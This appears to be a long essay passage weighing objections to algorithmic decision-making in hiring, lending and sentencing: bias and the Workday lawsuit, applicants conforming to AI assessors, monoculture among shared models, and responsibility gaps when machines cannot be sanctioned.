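A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be for outsiders to test a commercial tool. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he sued in February 2023. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

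In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims about age, according to HR Dive (2026). She later refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out using proxies such as gaps in employment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions or consider protected traits.

In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone the software had affected. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers who follow the case say that, by the plaintiffs' figures, the disparity in rejections was more than 18 standard deviations for black applicants and more than 15 for women. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but these numbers don't measure the size of the gap. With a million applicants in each of two groups and nine in ten rejected, a gap of less than one percentage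 point would reach 18 standard deviations. The numbers alone also can't establish whether the software caused the gap.

Workday replied on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers made all the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This last argument is weak, because unsuccessful applicants always report rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare how often each group of employers rejected similar people. Lin will hear both sides in March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

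### Scale, secrecy and the power to test

Critics can accept that algorithms are testable in principle and still object to how organisations use them, partly because of scale. A recruiter who unfairly rejects 2% of the 1,000 applicants she sees from some group harms 20 people. A program that unfairly rejects 2% of ten million such applicants harms 200,000, and it may reject the same person at one employer after another. BIN 1230 reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, though Workday's AI did not score all of them. Scale also makes corrections more valuable, since fixing one program can help everyone it judges, but someone has to find the fault first.

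Secrecy makes algorithmic bias harder to challenge. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* say there may have been few lawsuits over AI hiring because many applicants don't know that employers use it. Vendors can also withhold their methods from the people affected, as the developer of COMPAS did in *State v. Loomis*.

Even people who know about a tool may be unable to test it. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data contain no ages. So more than three years into the lawsuit, thousands of people who allege age discrimination apparently have no analysis of age. An independent auditor with access to the software could run it on stored applications, change the applicants' graduation dates and compare the scores.

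Some governments have tried to shift this balance. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The rule should encourage employers to test the tools they buy, but it doesn't give rejected applicants the data to run their own tests.

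### Bad algorithms or any algorithm?

Bias is an argument against bad algorithms, not against replacing human decision-makers in general. It is a reason to keep the humans only if they are less biased than the algorithm, and often they aren't. The medical school's program got its bias from the staff, who would have carried on discriminating without it. The New York bail algorithm could outperform the judges without jailing more black or Hispanic defendants. The trade-off between kinds of fairness exists whoever makes the decision.

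But the defenders' reply works only if someone independent can run the tests. A company that refuses outsiders access to its software can't cite testability as an advantage over human recruiters, and the software may affect far more people than any one recruiter does. Until outsiders can test such a tool on real cases, the risk of undetected bias is a good reason not to let it replace people.

Testing is also not enough when the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. A machine that predicted every arrest perfectly would meet all three fairness conditions and still treat people from heavily policed neighbourhoods as more dangerous than they are. A judge who relies on arrest records makes the same mistake, so returning the decision to her wouldn't help much. It would be better to predict something that depends less on where the police patrol, such as whether a defendant will come back to court.

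## The argument that people will conform to what the machine rewards

When people care about a decision and know what it depends on, they change what they can. Critics fear that if a single standard decides who gets loans and jobs, people will avoid risks, hide whatever is unusual about them and describe themselves as the kind of person they think the machine rewards. This can happen even when the standard is secret, because people also act on guesses. The objection would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes, because applicants lose something when they reshape themselves to meet its standard.

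Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, borrows a phrase from Donald MacKenzie and calls an algorithm "an engine, not a camera", because sorting people changes how they behave. The changes can be subtle. In 1927 the Dutch authorities began recording the cause of death for statistics separately from the public death certificate. Recorded deaths from syphilis and suicide in Amsterdam then rose considerably, because reporting the true cause no longer added to the family's pain. Slee expects people to respond most when they can easily change how they present themselves, when the change affects the result, and when the result matters to them.

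### Raising the bar

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, a lender announces a rule, and each applicant can change the facts the rule uses, and does so if the loan is worth at least as much to her as the change costs. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use this model to work out who is harmed when a lender tries to stop people gaming its rule.

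Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a credit score of 60 or more. A loan is worth £100 to each applicant, and each extra point costs £10, perhaps in fees for accounts the applicant doesn't need. An applicant will spend up to £100 to reach 60, which buys up to 10 points. Everyone who starts between 50 and 59 therefore moves up to 60, and the lender can no longer tell them from applicants who started at 60.

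The lender responds by raising the cutoff to 70. Now only people who started at 60 or above find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the lender accepts exactly the people it originally wanted. But an applicant with a score of 62, who used to get the loan without doing anything, must now spend £80 to reach 70. This makes her no more likely to repay, and after costs the loan is worth only £20 to her. A poorer applicant with the same score is just as likely to repay, but if each point costs him £20, he would have to spend £160, so he gives up.

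Milli and colleagues call the average cost to creditworthy people of qualifying for a loan the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, this burden rises whenever a lender becomes more accurate by allowing for gaming. Raising the cutoff score also widens the gap in burden between two groups if one faces higher costs or if its creditworthy members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues suggest that lenders should often choose a cutoff between one that ignores gaming and one that fully allows for it, which would let in some applicants who game the score but reduce the burden on creditworthy ones.

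The model assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues admit is unlikely. It also assumes that applicants' efforts to qualify don't change their chance of repaying. Newer work such as *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) still weighs gain against cost in the same way. The model doesn't require a computer, though, and would also apply to a bank manager who lent only to people in expensive suits.

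Lenders can also respond without raising their standards. Bambauer, in a law review article on gaming, lists secrecy, more complex models, frequent changes to the rule and a switch to facts that people can't easily alter. The last discourages gaming, but a rule that nobody can game also can't be satisfied by trying harder. Critics of conformity tend to overlook Bambauer's point that gaming can increase people's autonomy by giving them some control over the measure by which others judge them.

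### Guessing what an AI wants

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. They typically told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a human would, then asked both groups how they approached tasks. People who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, apparently because they believed an AI values analysis.

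In one study, a third group described themselves without expecting to be assessed, which gives a rough idea of what people say when they have nothing to gain. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, this group averaged 5.42, people expecting a human assessor averaged 5.60, and people expecting an AI averaged 5.85. So people adjusted their answers less than half as much for a human as for an AI. Exploratory measures suggest that they also played down their creativity and willingness to take risks more for an AI than for a human.

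The participants answered again at least four days later, some of them for a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculate that an employer who accepted only people scoring above 6 would choose 27% of participants under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Part of that figure probably reflects ordinary inconsistency, since some people's scores will cross any cutoff from one week to the next, even with the same assessor.

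The effect also appeared when the answers had consequences. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two event-planning jobs that differed only in who would assess the applications. Applicants who expected an AI to assess them rated their own analytical thinking at 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for the other applicants, though the two groups may have differed to begin with.

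These shifts are small, and they are averages. If everyone moves up by a quarter of a point, people are no more alike than they were. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a summary of the research, describes candidates as only "potentially more homogeneous". The shift also depended on a belief that may be false. When the researchers asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, the shift disappeared and even slightly reversed. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

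In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people work differently when they expect an AI to judge the result. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for twenty photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. They told some that ChatGPT would be the judge and the others that a human would. People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) in less time, and their captions were worse than others of the same length. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools. An employer might accept these effects to save money, since grading everything cost the researchers under $12 in fees by AI and $6,480 by hand.

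### Scores that come true

People can also conform to a prediction about themselves, even when nobody rewards them for it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, had 566 people play the borrower in a game of trust. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them to the borrower, in which case they tripled to 30 and the borrower could return any amount. In the basic game, borrowers returned 12.15 units on average.

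Other borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their survey answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, and that the investor had seen the prediction. They returned 13.45 units after a favourable prediction and 9.13 after an unfavourable one. After an unfavourable prediction, the investor therefore ended up with less than if he had kept his money.

Each borrower chose a repayment for each possible prediction before learning which one the model had made, so Bauer and Gill could see how people responded to a wrong one. Only wrong predictions clearly changed behaviour. Borrowers classed as generous based on a separate survey question returned 13.73 units in the basic game, but 9.49 if the model predicted that they would be selfish. Less generous borrowers returned 9.41 in the basic game and 12.46 if the model predicted generosity. As a result, the model's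 predictions were 19.4% more accurate once borrowers knew about them, although the model had not improved. A lender checking its records would see accurate predictions and have no reason to suspect that disclosing them had led some borrowers to repay less.

Predictions from human experts had a similar effect to the algorithm's when the investor hadn't seen them. After an unfavourable prediction, borrowers returned 10.74 units if it came from experts and 10.45 if it came from the algorithm. But when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, borrowers returned 12.03 units if he had overruled experts and only 9.13 if he had overruled the algorithm. Bauer and Gill argue that borrowers thought investors trusted experts more, and so saw overruling the experts as a greater kindness.

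The extra harm from algorithms therefore came from a human overriding the machine. A lender that let the machine decide would never lend to someone it had marked as a bad risk, so full replacement would avoid this problem. The stakes were also tiny, at ten cents a unit, and borrowers faced no penalty for keeping everything. A real loan contract would make it harder for borrowers to respond to a bad score by repaying less.

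### Machines writing for machines

Job applicants can now use one language model to write what another will read. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs from before such tools were common, had models write a new opening summary for each, and asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After they adjusted for the quality of the writing, the larger models' bias towards their own text ranged from 67% to 82%. The bias is the difference between the two summaries' chances of being chosen, so a model with a bias of 82% picks its own about 91 times in 100. Three of the models tended to prefer their own summary even when human readers thought the human's was better.

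In simulated shortlists, candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves. Employers can reduce this bias. When Xu and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, its bias fell from 79% to 30%. The same instruction reduced GPT-4o's bias only from 82% to 61%, but combining GPT-4o with two small models in a majority vote reduced the bias to 30%.

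The models' preferences among one another's writing were weaker and less consistent, so much of the advantage may disappear once every applicant uses a model. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them. Letters by the most favored model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the largest gain fell to 0.12 once the scorers could also see the CV.

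Applicants could still lose a place because of which model wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues gave all the stronger candidates letters from one model and all the weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, about two of the twenty-five stronger candidates lost their places for this reason, on top of about two who would have lost them anyway through random variation in scoring. The least successful letters came from small models that people can run for free on a laptop, so applicants who can't afford a better model are at a disadvantage.

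When the scorers saw only the letter, they most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which encourages applicants to repeat the employer's words. Style can also affect how models judge a CV. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that AI-polished prose is among the features that make their judgements most unstable.

### Conforming to a good rule

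Pagan and colleagues say their results don't show that AI screening is worse than human screening, and human gatekeepers encourage conformity too. The law-school ranking in Solove and Matsumi's example doesn't need machine learning, but Slee explains that schools had to go along with it because employers and students relied on it. Applicants' use of AI can also do harm whether a person or a machine reads the applications. Pagan and colleagues cite research on Freelancer.com that found AI made written applications much less informative and that, as a result, high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

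A rule can also be intended to make people conform. Slee considers an employer who selects applicants by whether they have a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get, only they will think it worth the effort, and the rule will keep working even though everybody knows it. If a degree is equally hard for everyone to get, it doesn't separate the able from the rest. Similarly, a borrower who raises her credit score by paying off debts becomes a safer customer, while one who raises it by opening three accounts she doesn't need only wastes money. Milli and colleagues' model covers only the second kind of borrower.

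Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends conforming even to a procedure that nobody can understand. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, in which she just does as she is told. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to is as safe from a burn as one who understands heat. A bank manager who follows an algorithm's risk categories may lend to the right businesses without knowing why they are right. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour. Patients rely on doctors' reasoning, and courts sometimes rely on that of other courts, which lets people achieve more than they could by working everything out for themselves.

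Ferreira accepts that mere conformity is second-best, because someone who doesn't know the reasons for a rule can't safely extend it to new cases. A bank manager who notices that the algorithm considers customer reviews may wrongly conclude that reviews are decisive. Ferreira also assumes that the procedure works, since he asks only whether its inscrutability makes it wrong to follow.

Ferreira's defence works better for the bank manager than for the applicant, though how readily officials should follow a score is a separate question. A child's reason for avoiding a stove doesn't affect how hot it is, but when applicants learn to raise a score without becoming safer borrowers, the score stops measuring what it used to. Similarly, a business that buys good reviews does what the algorithm rewards but defeats its purpose. Ferreira would not endorse this, because he requires a method to reach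 its goal reliably. His defence also doesn't help the applicants who played down their intuition, because they were conforming to a rule they had only imagined.

### When algorithms would be worse

Conformity counts against algorithms in particular only if people change their behavior more for a machine than they would for the humans it replaces. The changes must also be wasteful or harmful, meaning that people spend time or money raising their scores without becoming better borrowers or employees, or give up something more valuable than the loan or the job.

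The experiments give modest support to the first condition. People adjust their self-descriptions more for an AI, but because of a belief about AI that may fade as they get used to language models. Scale is a better reason to expect more conformity. Few people would change their habits to suit one loan officer's tastes, but a rule that most lenders use is worth studying, and worth paying a specialist to beat. This is an objection to having one standard everywhere, so using several different algorithms would weaken it as much as using several different people would.

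There is much less evidence that people will live more cautious, less individual lives. The experiments measured what people wrote or said about themselves in a short task, not whether anyone turned down an unusual job because it might lower a score. The fear is more plausible for a credit record, which follows a person for years, than for a single interview.

A lender can at least check whether the conformity is wasteful by comparing the repayment rates of people who raised their scores to 60 after the rule became known with those of people who already had that score. If the first group repays less often, the lender is rewarding people for gaming the score, and raising the required score would put part of the burden on honest applicants. If both groups repay equally often, the rule may have encouraged better financial habits, though the lender can't tell from repayment records what people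 gave up to acquire them.

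## The argument for many different deciders

When every lender uses the same rule, people face more pressure to conform, and anyone the rule is wrong about has no other lender to turn to. Computer scientists use the term "monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop.

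Critics of monoculture argue that variety protects opportunity, because someone rejected by one decider can try another. They also argue that a single system imposes one answer on everyone, even though reasonable people disagree about what punishment is for and what makes a good employee.

### Five lenders

Suppose sound applicants, meaning people who would repay, each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, all five reject about three in every 10,000 sound applicants (0.2⁵). If all five use one model, they reject the same 2,000. In both cases, sound applicants get an average of one wrongful rejection each. With independent lenders, about two-thirds of sound applicants get at least one rejection, but nearly all sound applicants find a loan.

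Variety among lenders also helps applicants who would default get loans. Suppose each lender approves 20% of these applicants. With a shared model, 20% of them can borrow, but with five independent lenders, 67% will be approved by at least one. This could be expensive for a lender like Maria's, which loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. The lenders could all become stricter, but they would then also reject more applicants who would repay.

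### When exclusion becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman (2022) give the best-known argument against monoculture in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They first concede that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the others merely by being arbitrary. They define an arbitrary decision as one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, so a rejected applicant would be complaining, oddly, that the manager had a duty to do what was good for herself. Rejecting him because of his race would wrong him, but not because the decision was arbitrary, since racial discrimination can serve an employer's aims.

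An arbitrary rule does more harm when every decision-maker uses it. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a set of lending records all happened to default. A model trained on those records may mark down every Williams graduate, though the pattern is a coincidence. A graduate can go elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but she can't borrow if they all do. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that does serve the lenders' aims may not justify so much harm.

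This seems right about the harm, but it leaves unclear who is responsible for it. If it isn't wrong for a lender to use a bad rule, it doesn't seem to become wrong just because the lender's competitors chose the same one. The complaint makes more sense against a government that allows the monopoly, and Creel and Hellman favour breaking up such monopolies. They warn that this may not be enough, because rival companies often train their models on the same data.

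### A better ranking with worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, not only for the people it misjudges.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

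The theorem needs two conditions:

1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
2. The firm that chooses second gets a better hire on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, their hires are worse in total than those their own recruiters would have found.

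Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan often use the Mallows model of ranking errors, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order. In that model, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
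|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its recruiters** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm gives this firm a better result in both columns, so both firms adopt it. They end up with 1.239 each, when they could have had 1.241. The firm that chooses first gains from the better ranking, but the firm that chooses second loses slightly more than the first gains, because it has to take the next name on the same imperfect list, when its own recruiters might have spotted someone the list underrated.

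The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, but they also describe a standard model of ranking errors in which sharing a list does no harm. So the theorem is a warning about algorithms that are only a little better than people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out how large the loss can get in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

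### How alike the outcomes are

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics built each client's models from the game results of at least 50 of that client's employees. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers usually rejected the rest.

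Among people who applied for ten positions, the models turned down 4% for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have been recommended by at least one. But applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The rejections may overlap partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers.

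Bommasani and colleagues believe that this pattern is specific to algorithms, because the results of the large field experiment at 108 American companies were almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used invented applicants with similar qualifications. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten good recruiters working independently would tend to reject the same weak ones. Nobody checked whether the 4% would have done the jobs well.

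Studies of language models have the same difficulty separating shared mistakes from shared good judgement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, testing each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. After the training, the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mostly because the training made the models less favourable to older people. But the models also became better at matching skills to jobs, which Bone and colleagues think is probably the main reason they agreed more.

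*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to isolate models' mistakes by comparing their ratings of CVs with human ratings. The gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65 for pairs of models from different companies, and only about 0.02 higher for pairs from the same company. Buying from a different vendor would therefore add little variety. However, if the human rater was wrong about a CV, both models would appear to make the same mistake, so the true correlation is probably lower.

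*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when leading models of 2025 had to pick a candidate, their wrong answers coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the models could decline to choose, their wrong answers coincided less often than chance, so an employer might get more variety by letting the software abstain. Waiting for better models may not help, since *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that similar patterns in several fields mostly persisted as the models improved.

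### Who goes without a job

Raghavan later co-wrote the most thorough defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms choose. Under a shared ranking, a firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on the list, so one rejection doesn't lead to rejection everywhere.

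Variety among deciders can also exclude someone whom everybody rates fairly well. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its favourite, and B is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have put the candidate rejected the first year at the top.

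Hedden and Raghavan are right that monoculture doesn't create unemployment just by rejecting the same people. Their reply works less well for loans. They say that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, but a lender that finds more sound borrowers can often raise more money. In the example of the five lenders, variety lets nearly 2,000 more sound applicants borrow, and they don't all have to displace other borrowers. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that a decent algorithm will respond when people gain new qualifications. But the Williams graduate can't change where she studied, so a shared mistake about her could last her whole career.

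Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If the first few recruiters happen to skip a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may show it to fewer people, and nobody finds out that the candidate was good. They prove a version of this for a simple case with two options of unknown quality, in which everyone picks whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share results are more likely than one group that shares everything to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. A run of bad luck can make one group abandon the better option permanently, but is unlikely to do so in every group.

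Their remedy is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many separate assessments. In their simulations of hiring, an ensemble chose better candidates than either an ordinary monoculture or a set of separate algorithms, because every decision drew on all the available information. But somebody has to produce the separate assessments first. They admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

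### Variety without people

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, ask what has to vary. They start from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach the opportunities beyond it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, the only good position in a society is warrior, and everyone takes a test for it at sixteen. Even if all the children had the same training, those with no talent for fighting would have no other route to a good life. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get round. Jain and colleagues define algorithmic pluralism as a state in which no set of algorithms is a severe bottleneck.

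On this view, different companies, software and criteria are useful only if they lead to different people getting opportunities. Having five lenders with five models doesn't help if they all reject the same applicants. Even a single algorithm could give different people opportunities, and Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and leaves out a different 1% each year. They therefore want regulators to find out who gets rejected everywhere, which no single employer can see. One firm may think it harmless to reject people with gaps in their employment, without knowing that every other firm does the same.

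Pluralism is a poor argument for human deciders as such, because algorithms can vary too. Creel and Hellman suggest training several models that are about equally accurate and picking one at random for each decision. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, both will sometimes get through, and the employer loses little or nothing. The five lenders could all buy the same set of models and still reject different people. The method works less well the more the models' mistakes overlap, and the evidence on language models suggests that they often do.

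Human mistakes also overlap. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. An applicant with a foreign accent may face the same prejudice at every firm, so replacing people with several different algorithms could increase her chances.

### Variety among judges

A defendant who dislikes her sentence can't take her case to another judge except by appealing, so when judges differ, her sentence depends partly on which one she happens to get. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg 2023) cites a Nebraska study in which one judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague's in similar cases. Creel and Hellman tolerate isolated arbitrary decisions, but not in criminal justice, where so much is at stake that courts have a duty to be accurate.

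Pluralists can still appeal to disagreement about what punishment is for. One judge may think a sentence should match the wrong done, and another that it should deter future crimes. An algorithm that decides every case has to adopt one view or a fixed mixture. But leaving the matter to individual judges is a strange way to respect the disagreement, because each defendant's sentence then depends on the view of the judge who hears the case. The argument works better for hiring than for sentencing, because judges in one country are supposed to apply the same law. Jain and colleagues point out that one employer may want to hire local people while another wants a more diverse team, and an applicant can look for an employer whose aims suit her.

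Removing disparity does not necessarily improve sentencing. Ryberg examines a proposal to train an algorithm on past sentences and show judges what their colleagues usually give, which would draw sentences closer to the average. Suppose the just sentence for some offence is 12 months, and half the judges give 12 while the other half give 24. If the algorithm persuades them all to give 18, the disparity disappears, but offenders still serve six months too many on average, and nobody gets the just sentence. Ryberg thinks something like this is likely, because many theorists who want punishment to be proportionate also think current sentences are much too harsh.

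One reply is that treating like cases alike is valuable in itself. Ryberg answers that it can't always take priority, because then a court that had wrongly given one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 years too. If equal treatment is only one value among others, somebody has to weigh it against getting the sentence right, and he knows of no theory that explains how. Disparity may also damage trust in the courts, but mainly when people notice it.

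The usual argument against noise leads to a different conclusion about this example, because the mean squared error falls from 72 to 36 when every judge gives 18 months. That measure counts each additional month of excess punishment as worse than the last. Ryberg briefly considers this idea and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has defended it. It isn't absurd, but anyone who relies on squared error to recommend a sentencing algorithm needs to defend it.

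Programmers could keep the algorithm from copying harsh sentences by training it on the sentences judges should have given. Ryberg doubts that this would work in practice, because judges would have to agree on the right sentence in many cases, and society would be unlikely to accept sentences so different from the punishments it has chosen.

Differences between judges make mistakes easier to find. The New York bail study, for instance, relied on the differences between lenient and strict judges. If one algorithm decided every case, nobody would learn how the people it always jailed would have behaved if released. The court could have the algorithm release some borderline defendants at random and observe how they behaved, but it would then have to tell the others that they were in jail because of chance. Some defendants are already in jail because they were assigned a strict judge, but courts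 don't tell them that.

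## The argument that a machine cannot be sanctioned

Critics of replacement think that anyone with a lot of power over other people should have something to lose. A defendant sent to jail knows which judge sent her there and can complain about him, and if he took a bribe he may go to prison. A careless loan officer risks dismissal, and her employer risks a lawsuit. An algorithm has no job, money or freedom to lose, and blaming it has no effect.

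In the deterrent version, sanctions matter because they make people careful. If that is their only purpose, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than an official who fears punishment doesn't need them. In the moral version, victims are entitled to an answer from whoever wronged them, and wrongdoers deserve blame, whether or not this affects later decisions. This version still counts against a more accurate machine, which would harm fewer people but couldn't answer to them.

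### Deterring the owner

Penalties cannot deter an algorithm, but they can give its owner a financial reason to prevent errors. In an invented example, a lender's software wrongly refuses 200 people a year because of a data error that a £50,000 annual check would prevent. If the lender has to pay £1,000 for each wrongful refusal, the check saves it £200,000 a year in payments. But if only one victim in ten finds out and sues, the lender expects to pay just £20,000, so skipping the check is cheaper. The payment would have to exceed £2,500 a case for the check to be worth its cost to the lender.

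Deterrence depends much more on how often victims discover mistakes and how much they can recover than on whether a person made each decision, since even a human loan officer has little to fear if they expect no complaints.

### The responsibility gap

Fining the owner is a weaker answer to the moral version of the argument, because a company that pays compensation may not deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for their machines because they can predict and control what the machines do. If a machine keeps learning after it is built, its makers may be unable to do either, and it seems unfair to blame them for a mistake they couldn't have foreseen. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that if a weapon did something that would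 be a war crime for a soldier, nobody could punish the weapon, and it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander.

John Danaher added the idea of a retribution gap in 2016. People who suffer a serious wrong want to punish someone who deserves it, and they may still want this when a machine did the harm. If nobody deserves punishment, the public may lose confidence in the law or look for a scapegoat, most obviously an employee who approved the machine's output without any real control over it. Danaher also noted that people who think retribution is a mistake might welcome the gap as a chance to move away from it.

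One reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink. A lender that lets an untested model refuse customers has made a similar choice. The reply doesn't work for a lender that tested its model carefully and still missed an error, but a careful official can also make a mistake that is nobody's fault. The gap in responsibility is therefore limited to mistakes for which a human decision-maker would have deserved blame but the people behind the machine don't.

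Pope Leo XIV made the moral version of this argument on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His worry about personhood seems right. If victims could sue only the machine, they could recover only the money its owner had set aside for it, and the owner would have less reason to prevent mistakes.

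### Can a gap be a good thing?

*The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues that a responsibility gap can be a reason to automate. Its example is a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should judge applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. But some of the officials' mistakes would be somebody's fault, and doing wrong is bad for the person who does it, who may lose her job or feel guilty. With the AI system, just as many applicants would be denied money they should have received, but no official would have wronged them.

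More controversially, Mainz and colleagues think doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer even if she never suffers for it. Suppose your daughter and another girl are badly hurt in a fight, and one of them attacked the other without justification. You would hope your daughter wasn't the attacker, even if nobody could ever find out who was.

Automation would also deprive officials of the credit for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply that credit and blame don't simply cancel out. Someone might judge two job applications correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice. If each correct decision scored +10 and each wrong one −10, both records would score +20, but most people would much rather have the first record. Mainz and colleagues claim only that a gap is one reason for automation and accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

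I would expect them to do so in most cases.

 

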